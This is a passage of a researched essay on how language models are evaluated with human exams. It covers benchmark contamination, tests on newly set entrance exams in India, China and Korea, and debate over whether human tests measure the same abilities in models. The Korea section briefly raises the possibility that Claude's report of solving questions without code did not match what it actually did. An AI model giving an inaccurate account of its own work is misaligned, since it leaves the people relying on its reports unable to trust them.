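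One prompt read only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and gave the right answer, 7. (The possible values of n are the divisors of 24 apart from 1.) Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, generated a different question about divisors and answered that.

The version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training recited much more than Llama. The table gives the results when the models saw the first 60% of each question:

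| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B recites the rest exactly | Llama 3.1-8B recites the rest exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The AIME is an American competition exam with 30 questions a year across two papers. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so its training data can't have included the last two sets in the table.

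The Qwen model also produced the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when it was given only 60% of each question's text, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. It must therefore have memorised many of the answers as well as the questions.

The method can also flag questions that a model hasn't seen. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of each question, Qwen correctly finished 5 of the 30 from AIME 2025, which it can't have seen, and Llama finished 3. The last few words of an exam question are sometimes easy to guess. The method can also miss contamination, because a model can benefit from having seen a question it can't recite, particularly if it saw a reworded version. Failure to recite is therefore weak evidence that a model's data was uncontaminated.

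Memorised questions had already confused research on how to train models. Several groups had reported that Qwen got better at MATH-500 even when they rewarded its answers at random, which should teach it nothing. Wu and colleagues got the same result on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had made it easier for Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. Other researchers think the rewards brought out useful habits Qwen already had, such as working through a problem in code.

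### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published just before and just after its training data ends. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticised GPT-4's exam scores, tried this with Codeforces problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, around the time its training data ended. Problems are unlikely to have become so much harder in a week, so this is strong evidence of memorisation. The result also helps to explain why GPT-4 got a low rating when OpenAI tested it on recent contests.

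Most comparisons are less clear, because the old and new questions are often a year or more apart and the exam may have become harder in the meantime. The cutoff may be less definite if the developer adds newer data in later training, and new questions may resemble old ones. The method works best when researchers test a model as soon as the exam is released, before anyone can have trained on it.

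### GSM1k: writing a new version of the test

Another approach is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. One GSM8K problem reads: "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." The question is how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

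The team at the data company Scale AI had people write 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. They threw out any problem that a second person answered differently, made further checks, and then removed more so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. They called the final 1,205 problems GSM1k and kept them private.

The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier.

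The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. The pattern varied by family:

| Model family | Drop from GSM8K to GSM1k |
|---|---|
| Phi, Mistral | In almost every version and size, except Mistral Large |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma, CodeLlama | Similar pattern, but weaker |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini | Little or none |

The leading models' developers may have cleaned their data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the questions beforehand made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Even models whose scores dropped could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

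A drop in score doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model trained on it. This likelihood had a correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. One model with a particularly large drop was not especially likely to generate the questions, and the Llemma models had no real drop although their training data contained a few of the questions. Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

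### GSM-Symbolic: changing the names and numbers

Writing 1,205 new problems by hand is expensive. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. The problem about James's letters, for example, could become "[name] writes an [x]-page letter to [y] friends [z] times a week", with the answer 52xyz. The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models.

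On the original problems, 21 of the 25 models scored in the upper part of the range of their scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The drop was larger for small models such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3, and negligible for GPT-4o, OpenAI's strongest general model at the time.

In a further test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Scores fell by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

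Critics questioned the statistics. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* uses the study as an example of gaps in the analysis of AI test results. The Apple team had been struck, for instance, that Gemma2-9B's scores varied by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems. But a model that gets 90% right on average will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 points

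The best and worst of 50 such sets could easily be 13 points apart. This kind of chance doesn't explain why 21 models did better on the originals. But all of them took the same 100 originals, and if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them, whatever was in its training data. The Apple team tried to prevent this by keeping the numbers close to the original range. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) treats larger numbers as a possible cause of the drop, to be tested separately from the change of wording.

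*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection to the extra clauses, arguing that many such clauses could reasonably change the answer. The Apple team had not released its own set, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, so a sensible student would probably adjust the score.

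With all 945 clauses, scores fell about as much as in the Apple study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified only 117 as truly irrelevant, such as a discount on orders much larger than the one in the question. With these clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its smaller loss here must come from the choice of clauses, not from progress in AI since 2024.

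The sample of 117 questions is too small to rule out a drop of a few points. A language model chose which clauses to keep, so it may have removed some that would confuse language models but not a person. When Claude Opus made the choice, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

Other tests from 2026 gave mixed results on how well newer models cope with altered questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distractions, while the stronger models mostly coped with changes of wording and layout. But in *GSM-SEM* (2026), which changes the problems' meaning as well as their wording, all 14 models did significantly worse than on the originals, including strong reasoning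 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing a problem's meaning can make it harder, so this drop isn't a clean measure of memorisation.

### How much of the score contamination explains

The effect of contamination on scores varied widely among models from 2023 and 2024. On primary-school arithmetic, it was at most about 8 points for the worst-affected models and close to zero for the leading ones. Exact copies of exam questions in the training data probably added little to GPT-4's published exam scores, though OpenAI's search would have missed reworded questions. The effect may have been much larger for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, because the model could correctly answer about half the questions without seeing them in full. It could presumably have solved many of these anyway, so this doesn't mean that half its score came from memory.

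Exact copies probably explain very little of the leading 2026 models' performance on simple arithmetic, where the best evidence shows almost no drop on altered questions. Reworded copies are harder to rule out on older exams. Spiesberger and colleagues measured an effect of 10 to 11 points, but only in small models on one benchmark, and nobody outside the companies can search the leading models' training data to check whether the figure applies to them. Without reworded copies, a model that scores 97% on an old exam might have scored 87% or 96%.

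Neither kind of copy can explain a model's marks on an exam newer than the model, such as the University of Tokyo's in February 2026, though training on similar questions might. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend giving the model a second test of the same subject. If only the first score rose, the model has probably learned that test rather than the subject.

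## Models on newly set exams in China, Korea and India

China, South Korea and India set new university entrance exams every year, and researchers and journalists often give them to models within days or weeks, as LifePrompt did in Tokyo. When an exam is newer than the model, copies in the training data can't explain a high score, but a web search during the test or generous marking could.

### GPT-4 on India's 2023 engineering exam

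The Indian Institutes of Technology use JEE Advanced, two three-hour papers in physics, chemistry and mathematics, to select students. Only students who did well in an earlier exam may take it. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) collected 515 questions from 2016 to 2023 into the JEEBench benchmark. To compare GPT-4 with students, they used only the 2023 exam, released on 4 June, and a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

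This GPT-4 could read only text. The researchers dropped the 37 questions with images and gave it the other 65, worth 229 of the exam's 360 marks. GPT-4 earned 49, or 21%. They then scaled this up to the whole exam:

49 × 360 / 229 = 77

The top 10% of candidates scored about 97 or more, and the top 20% about 70 or more. A score of 77 is therefore between the 80th and 90th percentiles, closer to the 80th.

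The projection assumes that the questions with images were as hard, on average, as the others, which would give GPT-4 about 28 of the remaining 131 marks. They may have been equally hard for students, but GPT-4 couldn't see the images. If it had earned nothing on those questions, its total would have been 49, which is 21 marks short of the 80th percentile.

The score also reflects some help with deciding when to answer. On questions with one correct option, a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1, so a candidate with a chance p of being right can expect 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 marks. Answering is therefore better than skipping if p is above one quarter. When Arora and colleagues explained the marking rules to GPT-4 and let it skip questions, its total on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074. They therefore had it answer each question eight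 times and kept an option only if it came up often enough. On the 2022 and 2023 papers, this rule earned only 3 more marks than a simple vote among the answers would have.

### Conflicting results on the 2025 paper

By 2025 the leading models could read images, and their scores on JEE Advanced were far higher. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, gave 17 models pictures of the questions in English and Hindi. GPT-5 earned 291 of 360 marks, compared with 332 for the best student and a qualifying mark of 74. Other researchers got very different results from some of the same models:

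| Model and measure | Mukherjee and Ghosh | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks out of 360 | 254 | 336.2 (ByteDance) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions right | 80% | 97% (*Aryabhata 2*) |
| GPT-5 mini, questions right | 71% | 94% (*Aryabhata 2*) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored every student in India in the ByteDance test, according to Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank*. In Mukherjee and Ghosh's test, however, it scored 78 marks below the top student.

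*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a paper that introduces a model for science and mathematics problems, seems to report scores for only part of the exam. Its percentages fit a set of 63 questions, only 12 of them in physics, whereas Mukherjee and Ghosh used about 95 questions. The missing questions may be mostly ones with figures, and their absence would make the set easier for a model.

This doesn't explain ByteDance's result, because ByteDance also used images of the questions. It ranked Google's Gemini above its own models, so self-promotion is unlikely to explain Gemini's high score. The two teams may have used different versions of Gemini or images of different quality. Mukherjee and Ghosh found that the format matters a great deal. GPT-5 got 79% of the questions right from images, 61% from text extracted by a good program, and 27% from text garbled by a poor one.

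Mukherjee and Ghosh also compared the new paper with those from 2019 to 2024. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on the old questions and 79.5% on the new ones. Memorisation of the old questions or a harder new paper could cause such a drop. Chance also affects the scores, which have a standard deviation of about 4 points for a model that averages 80% on sets of 95 questions.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, two months after the answers appeared online, so we have to rely on OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024 for evidence that it hadn't seen them. The evidence is stronger for o3, which OpenAI released in April, before the exam. o3 earned 240 marks, about three times GPT-4's projected total two years earlier.

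### The 2026 gaokao

China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, is harder to mark because it includes essays and full mathematical solutions. Candidates take Chinese, mathematics and English, then physics or history, and two further subjects, for a total of 750 marks. In *Guangdong Gaokao Results Are Out* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reports on eight Chinese and American models it tested on that June's papers.

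Two experienced teachers marked the written answers independently, without knowing which model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first in the physics track with 708 marks, or 94%. Guangdong withholds the exact marks of its highest-scoring students, and the newspaper put both models in that group. Only Spark scored above 700 in the history track.

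The newspaper didn't have official copies of the papers, so it pieced the questions together from several versions circulating online and acknowledged that they might not match the real exam exactly. It couldn't find the complete Guangdong geography paper and substituted one from Shandong province it considered similar. Geography counts only towards the history track, so the substitution didn't affect the 708.

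Poor images of exam papers can lower a model's score. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) reports that the company's model scored 648 on the science track in a similar test using the previous year's gaokao. The total rose to 676 after ByteDance obtained sharper images of the biology and chemistry papers. ByteDance also automatically gave every model full marks for English listening.

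In the 2026 test, the models lost marks mainly on writing and on the hardest mathematics. The best Chinese essay, by Alibaba's Qwen, got 57 out of 60. It lost one mark for its length of 1,228 characters and two for an ordinary theme and a weak ending. The lowest-scoring essay got 53, partly because it listed stock examples about epidemics and disaster relief without describing any particular person. In mathematics, some models skipped steps or used methods outside the school syllabus. Spark lost 2 of the 17 marks on the last problem for using university notation.

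Wu Kang, a mathematics educator, told the newspaper that AI would get full marks on the gaokao mathematics paper in about a year. A week earlier, the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi had reported in *From Full Marks in Gaokao Mathematics to AI Help with University Applications* (2026) that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao had already scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics, along with 142 in Chinese. Zhidongxi also used questions that people had recalled online. It didn't name the models it compared with Yuanbao, so nobody can check the ranking.

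Full marks didn't require complete reasoning on every question. One multiple-choice question gave the numbers 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and the odd numbers from 7 to 19. Candidates had to divide the twelve numbers into six pairs whose sums rise by the same amount d, and choose d from 2, 4, 6 and 8. All the numbers add up to 108, so if the smallest sum is u,

6u + 15d = 108

Yuanbao tried each option. If d is 6, then u is 3, but no pair adds up to less than 4. If d is 8, then u is negative, and if d is 2, then u is 13, which is impossible because two odd numbers have an even sum. That leaves 4, which works with the pairs 3 + 5, 1 + 11, 3 + 13, 5 + 15, 7 + 17 and 9 + 19. Students use the same shortcut. Zhidongxi found small gaps in Yuanbao's reasoning on two other questions, but Yuanbao lost no marks for them because only the final answers counted. Zhidongxi found almost nothing to criticise in Yuanbao's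 proof for the last problem, which candidates have to write out.

### Korea's exam in November 2026

South Korea held its university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test, on 19 November 2026. The next day, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reported the Korea Times's results for three AI products. Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, so the questions can't have been in its training data.

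| Product | English reading (28 questions) | Mathematics (46 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 |

Of the 46 mathematics questions, ChatGPT answered 32 correctly and two incorrectly, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Perplexity left two questions blank because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the uploaded files. The 46 questions include all three elective sections, although a student takes only one, so these totals don't convert directly into a student's score or percentile.

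Claude wrote and ran Python code on two probability questions to list every possible combination and check its answers. This made the questions easier than they are for a student, who has to count the combinations without listing them all. The code probably made little difference to Claude's total, since Claude reported solving the other questions without it, but that report may not match what Claude did.

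When Arora and colleagues gave a later version of GPT-4 a simple calculator in 2023, its score on JEEBench fell from 30% to 27%, partly because the model tried to use functions that didn't exist.

Jung says the exercise was not a controlled ranking, because settings and tool use differed and the timings were approximate. The newspaper also compared a paid model with two free products, so ChatGPT's 32 doesn't show what OpenAI's best model could do. The official answers were available by the time the newspaper checked the results, and the article doesn't mention whether the products could search the web. Perplexity left questions blank, which suggests that it, at least, wasn't copying an answer key.

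### How to run a fairer test

Most of these problems have practical solutions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), which tested four models through their ordinary chat interfaces, recommends several for future work: fixed model versions, no web search, repeated runs, a second marker and results from human candidates. A full protocol could work like this:

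1. Before the exam, have an organiser with no stake in the result publish the list of models, the exact versions, the prompt and the marking rules. Choose only versions released before the exam, and report every model on the list.
2. Get the official paper and give every model the same sharp images of every page. If a model can't attempt a part, such as listening, report that part separately and don't assume full marks.
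3. Run the models as soon as the exam ends, with web search off, and keep complete logs.
4. Run each model once without tools and once with code, and publish both scores.
5. Repeat each run about ten times and report the average and the spread.
6. Mix the models' written answers with those of real students, so that the markers can't assume that every script came from a machine. Have two trained examiners mark each one, and publish both marks.
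7. Publish the answers and the source of the funding, and compare the scores with the official results of everyone who took the exam.

Repeating the test matters because leading models often have similar scores. The Yangcheng Evening News let each model answer only once, so one different answer could have broken the tie at 708. Mukherjee and Ghosh ran one mid-sized model 32 times on the same questions, and its score ranged from 28.4% to 31.7%.

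The organiser's independence matters too. ByteDance had experienced graders mark anonymous answers and published its grading details, but it chose which models to compare with its own. Toshin and LifePrompt tested models on the same Tokyo exam and got different winners, so a company that could choose among several such tests would have a good chance of finding one that its product won.

Practice on similar questions is the hardest factor to control for. Indian coaching companies publish detailed solutions to every past JEE Advanced paper, and a model may have trained on all of them. A total score on a new paper is therefore not enough to show whether a model can handle an unfamiliar problem.

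Students' results on individual questions would help show whether a model can handle new problems. In 2026, 179,694 candidates sat both papers of the exam, and the best scored 330 out of 360, according to the organisers' *JEE (Advanced) 2026 Results Press Release*. Amar Ujala's *JEE Advanced* (2026), which draws on the exam committee's report, adds that only 209 of them got full marks on one mathematics question. Most of these students had probably spent years on past papers, so the question probably requires more than a method they had all practised. If a model solved it repeatedly, without search or code, that would be better evidence that it can handle new problems than a few extra marks on the whole exam. Someone would still have to read the solution, since students can also fail a question because it is long or badly worded.

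## Whether an exam measures the same thing in a model as in a student

Using a new exam paper, strict marking and no web search can show that a model earned its marks, but knowing what those marks mean takes other evidence. For students, that evidence includes decades of research comparing SAT scores with later grades. Nobody has a similar record for language models.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and design new ones for it. They compare a model's exam score to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean what it does for a person.

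### The argument from measurement invariance

Their argument has five steps:

1. Test designers start from a human trait, such as mathematical reasoning, and write questions that should draw on it.
2. They try the questions on a sample of the people the test is for, and keep the ones that fit the trait.
3. They check that the scores predict how such people behave elsewhere.
4. A language model doesn't belong to that population. A question may draw on something different in a model, and the trait itself may not exist there.
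5. Nobody should therefore treat a model's score as a measure of the human trait until someone has shown measurement invariance, meaning that the test works in the same way for both groups.

The first three steps are a fair description of how the SAT earned its reputation. The fourth only raises a possibility, so it needs evidence. Sühr and colleagues look for it with a simple model of how a person answers a question:

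X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer, ξ the trait, α the question's baseline and ε everything else that affects the answer. The loading, λ, is how strongly the trait affects the answer. If the loadings differ between two groups, the question doesn't measure the same thing in both.

One worked example uses a statement about being inventive from a personality questionnaire. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait accounts for 36% of the variation in answers (.60 squared). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait accounts for about 6%.

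This is weak evidence about exams. The 100 runs came from one model and differed only because of randomness in its choice of words, so the experiment is more like giving one person the questionnaire 100 times than testing 100 people. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They accept that treating one model as a population is debatable.

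Exams also have right answers, unlike personality questionnaires. A proof is valid whoever wrote it, so a model with full marks on Tokyo's mathematics papers has solved those problems whether or not invariance holds. The fifth step is sound when someone also infers from the marks that the model has a student's mathematical ability and everything that usually comes with it.

Exam scores could help predict what a model can do even without invariance, that is, even if they reflect a different ability in models than in students. Researchers could establish this predictive validity, as they have for the SAT, by checking across many models whether exam scores correlate strongly with performance at some useful job.

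### One general factor across many models

Studies that compare many models' scores on different tests offer some support for this. They rely mainly on factor analysis, which psychologists use to find out what a set of tests has in common.

Suppose a large group takes three tests. The correlation is .72 between reading and science, .63 between reading and mathematics, and .56 between science and mathematics. The simplest explanation is a single hidden factor that affects all three tests. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings:

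r = λ₁ × λ₂

Loadings of .9 for reading, .8 for science and .7 for mathematics reproduce all three correlations. Squaring the loadings gives .81, .64 and .49, so on average the factor accounts for 65% of the variation in scores. Three tests are too few to check the explanation, because some set of three loadings will usually match three correlations. With four tests, four loadings have to match six correlations, which may be impossible.

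Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, correlated the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They took the scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was .73, compared with .45 to .50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% for people. Models that do well on one test therefore tend to do well on others, more consistently than people do.

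Other studies also find that models' scores on different tests are correlated, but they differ on how strongly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the average correlation between tasks was only .56.

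Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in the models' scores, but not the pattern of narrower abilities seen in people. They had sorted their tests into four abilities taken from research on people: reasoning, reading and writing, specialised knowledge, and mathematical knowledge. When they fitted this structure to the models' scores, some variances came out negative, which is impossible. They settled on the general factor plus one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge.

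The correlations show why the human categories didn't work. The researchers had classed both HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation to a story, and a set of elementary mathematics questions as reasoning, but scores on the two had a correlation of only .45. HellaSwag had a correlation of .95 with WinoGrande, a test of interpreting ambiguous sentences that they had classed as reading.

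The general factor may also be narrower than its name suggests. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac avoided calling the factor "intelligence" and left open whether it reflects something closer to what a model has learned.

### A common factor without a common cause

Even a very strong general factor doesn't prove that one ability lies behind all the tests. In this invented example, four exams each draw on three of four skills, and the skills are completely unrelated to one another:

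| Exam | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Recall of facts | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Physics | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Word problems | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Geography | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two of the four exams share two of their three skills. If the skills count equally, the correlation between any two exams is 2/3. A single factor with a loading of .82 on each exam fits these correlations perfectly and accounts for 67% of the variation, about as much as Ilić and Gignac found. Yet no skill is needed for all four exams, and the general factor doesn't correspond to anything a candidate has.

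The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used this kind of argument in 1916 against the idea that people have a single general intelligence, and psychologists still disagree about it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives two further reasons why models' scores would share a common factor. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers design each new model to improve on the last, so newer models tend to do better at everything.

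Krakauer tested the second explanation on 19 models and five benchmarks using principal components analysis, which is related to factor analysis but tends to give higher percentages. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the general improvement over time by comparing each model's score with the score its release date would predict. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the shared variation.

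Model size explains another part. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated .54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, which corresponds to 29% of the variation. A factor that partly reflects size can still help predict how a model will do on a new test. But students don't differ from one another the way a model with 1 billion parameters differs from one with 70 billion, so it would be a coincidence if the general factor in models were the same as the one in students.

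Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Across four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. As he acknowledges, four models are too few to confirm this. Recent models also score similarly, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations, as it did for the undergraduates in Frey and Detterman's study of the SAT.

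His other evidence for specialisation is partly a product of the method. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −.24. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, so what remains must roughly cancel out, which alone pushes the average correlation towards −1/(5 − 1), or −.25. The few positive correlations are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (.59) and between primary-school arithmetic and programming (.53).

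### Scoring models on a human theory of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use research on human abilities as a checklist. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and level of abilities of a well-educated adult. To decide which abilities count, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. They choose ten broad abilities, give each a weight of 10%, and score a system on tasks for each one:

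| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

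The invariance argument is weaker against a checklist, because anyone can check whether a system remembers a story from an earlier session without assuming that it has a hidden trait called memory. The argument applies more strongly when a few tasks are used to represent a whole ability. Repeating a list of digits is a good sign of working memory in people, but it might not be in a model. The total also depends on the equal weights, which the researchers chose to reward breadth. Olawale Salaudeen of MIT, an author of both this paper and *Position*, presumably finds the two compatible.

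The table helps explain why exams make models look more capable than they are. School exams mostly test knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 points on these three abilities, but only 28 out of 70 on the other seven. A student with such strong academic skills would almost certainly be able to form new memories, but GPT-5 scored zero on that ability.

Models can have very uneven abilities and still show a strong general factor, because factor analysis depends only on differences between models. If every model scores zero on long-term memory, those scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. A general factor across models therefore gives no information about an ability that all of them lack.

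### Whether models miss the questions that students miss

If an exam measures the same ability in models as in students, questions that are hard for students should also be hard for models. Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, compared six models with five students on questions from the SAT, the GRE and three other exams. They could sort the GRE questions by difficulty because text-completion questions get harder as the number of blanks rises from one to three, and the exam's makers label mathematics questions as medium or hard.

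The students did significantly worse as the questions got harder, but the models showed no clear decline. If this is right, it is direct evidence against invariance. The formula behind SAT scores assumes that everyone is less likely to answer harder questions correctly. If human difficulty ratings don't apply to a model, the formula can't properly use the model's answers to place its ability on the students' scale.

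This result calls for caution, partly because the study had only five students, and their scores on one SAT task had a standard deviation of 14 points. Some of the models' scores are also suspiciously low. GPT-5 got between 29 and 48% on GRE questions that require a numerical answer, depending on the prompt, although OpenAI had reported 33 right answers out of 40 for the much weaker GPT-4 on GRE mathematics. The settings that Tang and colleagues list would end a model's answer at the first line break, which may have cut some solutions short and hidden a real effect of difficulty.

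Accuracy at each level of difficulty is a coarse comparison, because a student and a model could both get 60% of the hard questions right and miss entirely different ones.

One type of question on the GMAT, a business school entrance exam, requires candidates to combine a written passage with a table. The students got 59% of these right, while GPT-5 got 16% when told to reason step by step. When Tang and colleagues told it to match the text to the table before calculating anything, it got 72%. GPT-5 seems to have scored 16% mainly because it skipped a step that most students take without being told, whereas a teacher who saw a student get the same score might suspect weak arithmetic or poor reading.

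The researchers also showed models a wrong option with a plausible justification and asked whether to accept it. Even models that solved the questions well, including GPT-5, often accepted wrong options. This matters for using a high-scoring model as a tutor, because a tutor has to recognise what is wrong with a student's answer.

### GPT-4 as a fixed test-taker

Suresh and Rawat (2026), in *Artificial Test-Takers as Transformed Controls*, need models and students to find the same questions hard, because they use changes in GPT-4's score to track the difficulty of SAT mathematics from 2007 to 2023. They put together 50 exams for each year from that year's questions, gave them all to GPT-4 under the same settings, and used the results to correct the students' scores:

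change in students' performance = change in their scores − change in GPT-4's scores

*GPT takes the SAT*, an earlier version of the study, found that GPT-4's score rose by 71 points between the 2008 and 2023 tests while the students' average fell by 36, a corrected decline of 107 points. The 2026 version measures from 2012 and finds a decline of 34 points. The different starting years make it hard to tell how much of the difference between the two estimates comes from changes in the data or method.

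Both versions assume that a change in the exam affects GPT-4 and students of constant ability equally. Suppose the College Board replaced some geometry questions with word problems that students find just as hard. If GPT-4 is better at word problems, its score might rise by 40 points while the students' average stays the same. The formula would then show a 40-point decline in students' performance, even though their performance hadn't changed.

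The real SAT changed in much this way. The 2016 redesign reduced geometry and added word problems and data analysis, and GPT-4's scores rose especially after it. The earlier version of Suresh and Rawat's study left out questions with graphs or large tables, because GPT-4 could read only text, and didn't let the model work through a problem before answering. They argued in that version that such peculiarities cancel out because the same model takes every exam. That is true of a weakness that loses the same marks every year, but not of one that mainly affects a type of question that has become more or less common.

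A direct check would be to give a few hundred students a mixture of old and new questions and compare their mistakes with GPT-4's. Running several unrelated models would be cheaper and would at least show whether the decline depends on the choice of model. Without such a check, the size of the decline is uncertain. Tang and colleagues' findings also give some reason to doubt the assumption.

### Exam success and ARC-AGI-3

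Another way to find out what an exam score means is to give the same model a very different task. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly 90% on the University of Tokyo's exam in Toshin's test, and GPT-5.2 outscored every successful applicant in LifePrompt's test. The following month the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, released *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

This benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what each move does and what counts as winning. Human testers have solved every game, but the best-performing leading model, the same Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%. The scoring rewards efficient play, so this doesn't mean the model completed one game in 200, but it was still a very poor result for a system that could have passed Tokyo's exam.

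A person who can write complete proofs for new problems can almost certainly work out the rules of a simple game. The contrast with models is strong evidence that, in early 2026, an excellent exam result did not imply a general ability to reason about unfamiliar situations. Davis had made a similar argument about common sense years earlier, but he had to rely mostly on invented questions.

The contrast doesn't show that the models passed the exam without reasoning. They did well on exam papers written after their training, and leading models' scores drop only slightly when researchers alter simple arithmetic questions. Like an entrance exam, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure general reasoning alone. Its games also require other skills, such as keeping track of a long series of moves, and a model might fail because it lacks one of them.

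The gap also closed quickly. In September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of during a game. Since the model was the same in both tests, much of the ability it seemed to lack depended on the surrounding software.

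Anyone who concluded in March that a model with top marks in Tokyo could handle the games would have been wrong about the models of the time, and the September scores don't change that. They also can't settle whether Astra has general reasoning, because developers can prepare a model for a type of game just as they can for a type of exam. The foundation did not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Tests designed for machines

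Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests around the ways models actually differ, but they admit that some basic questions are unanswered. Psychologists calibrate a test on a representative sample of people, and nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of the same few. Any sample would also go out of date within months.

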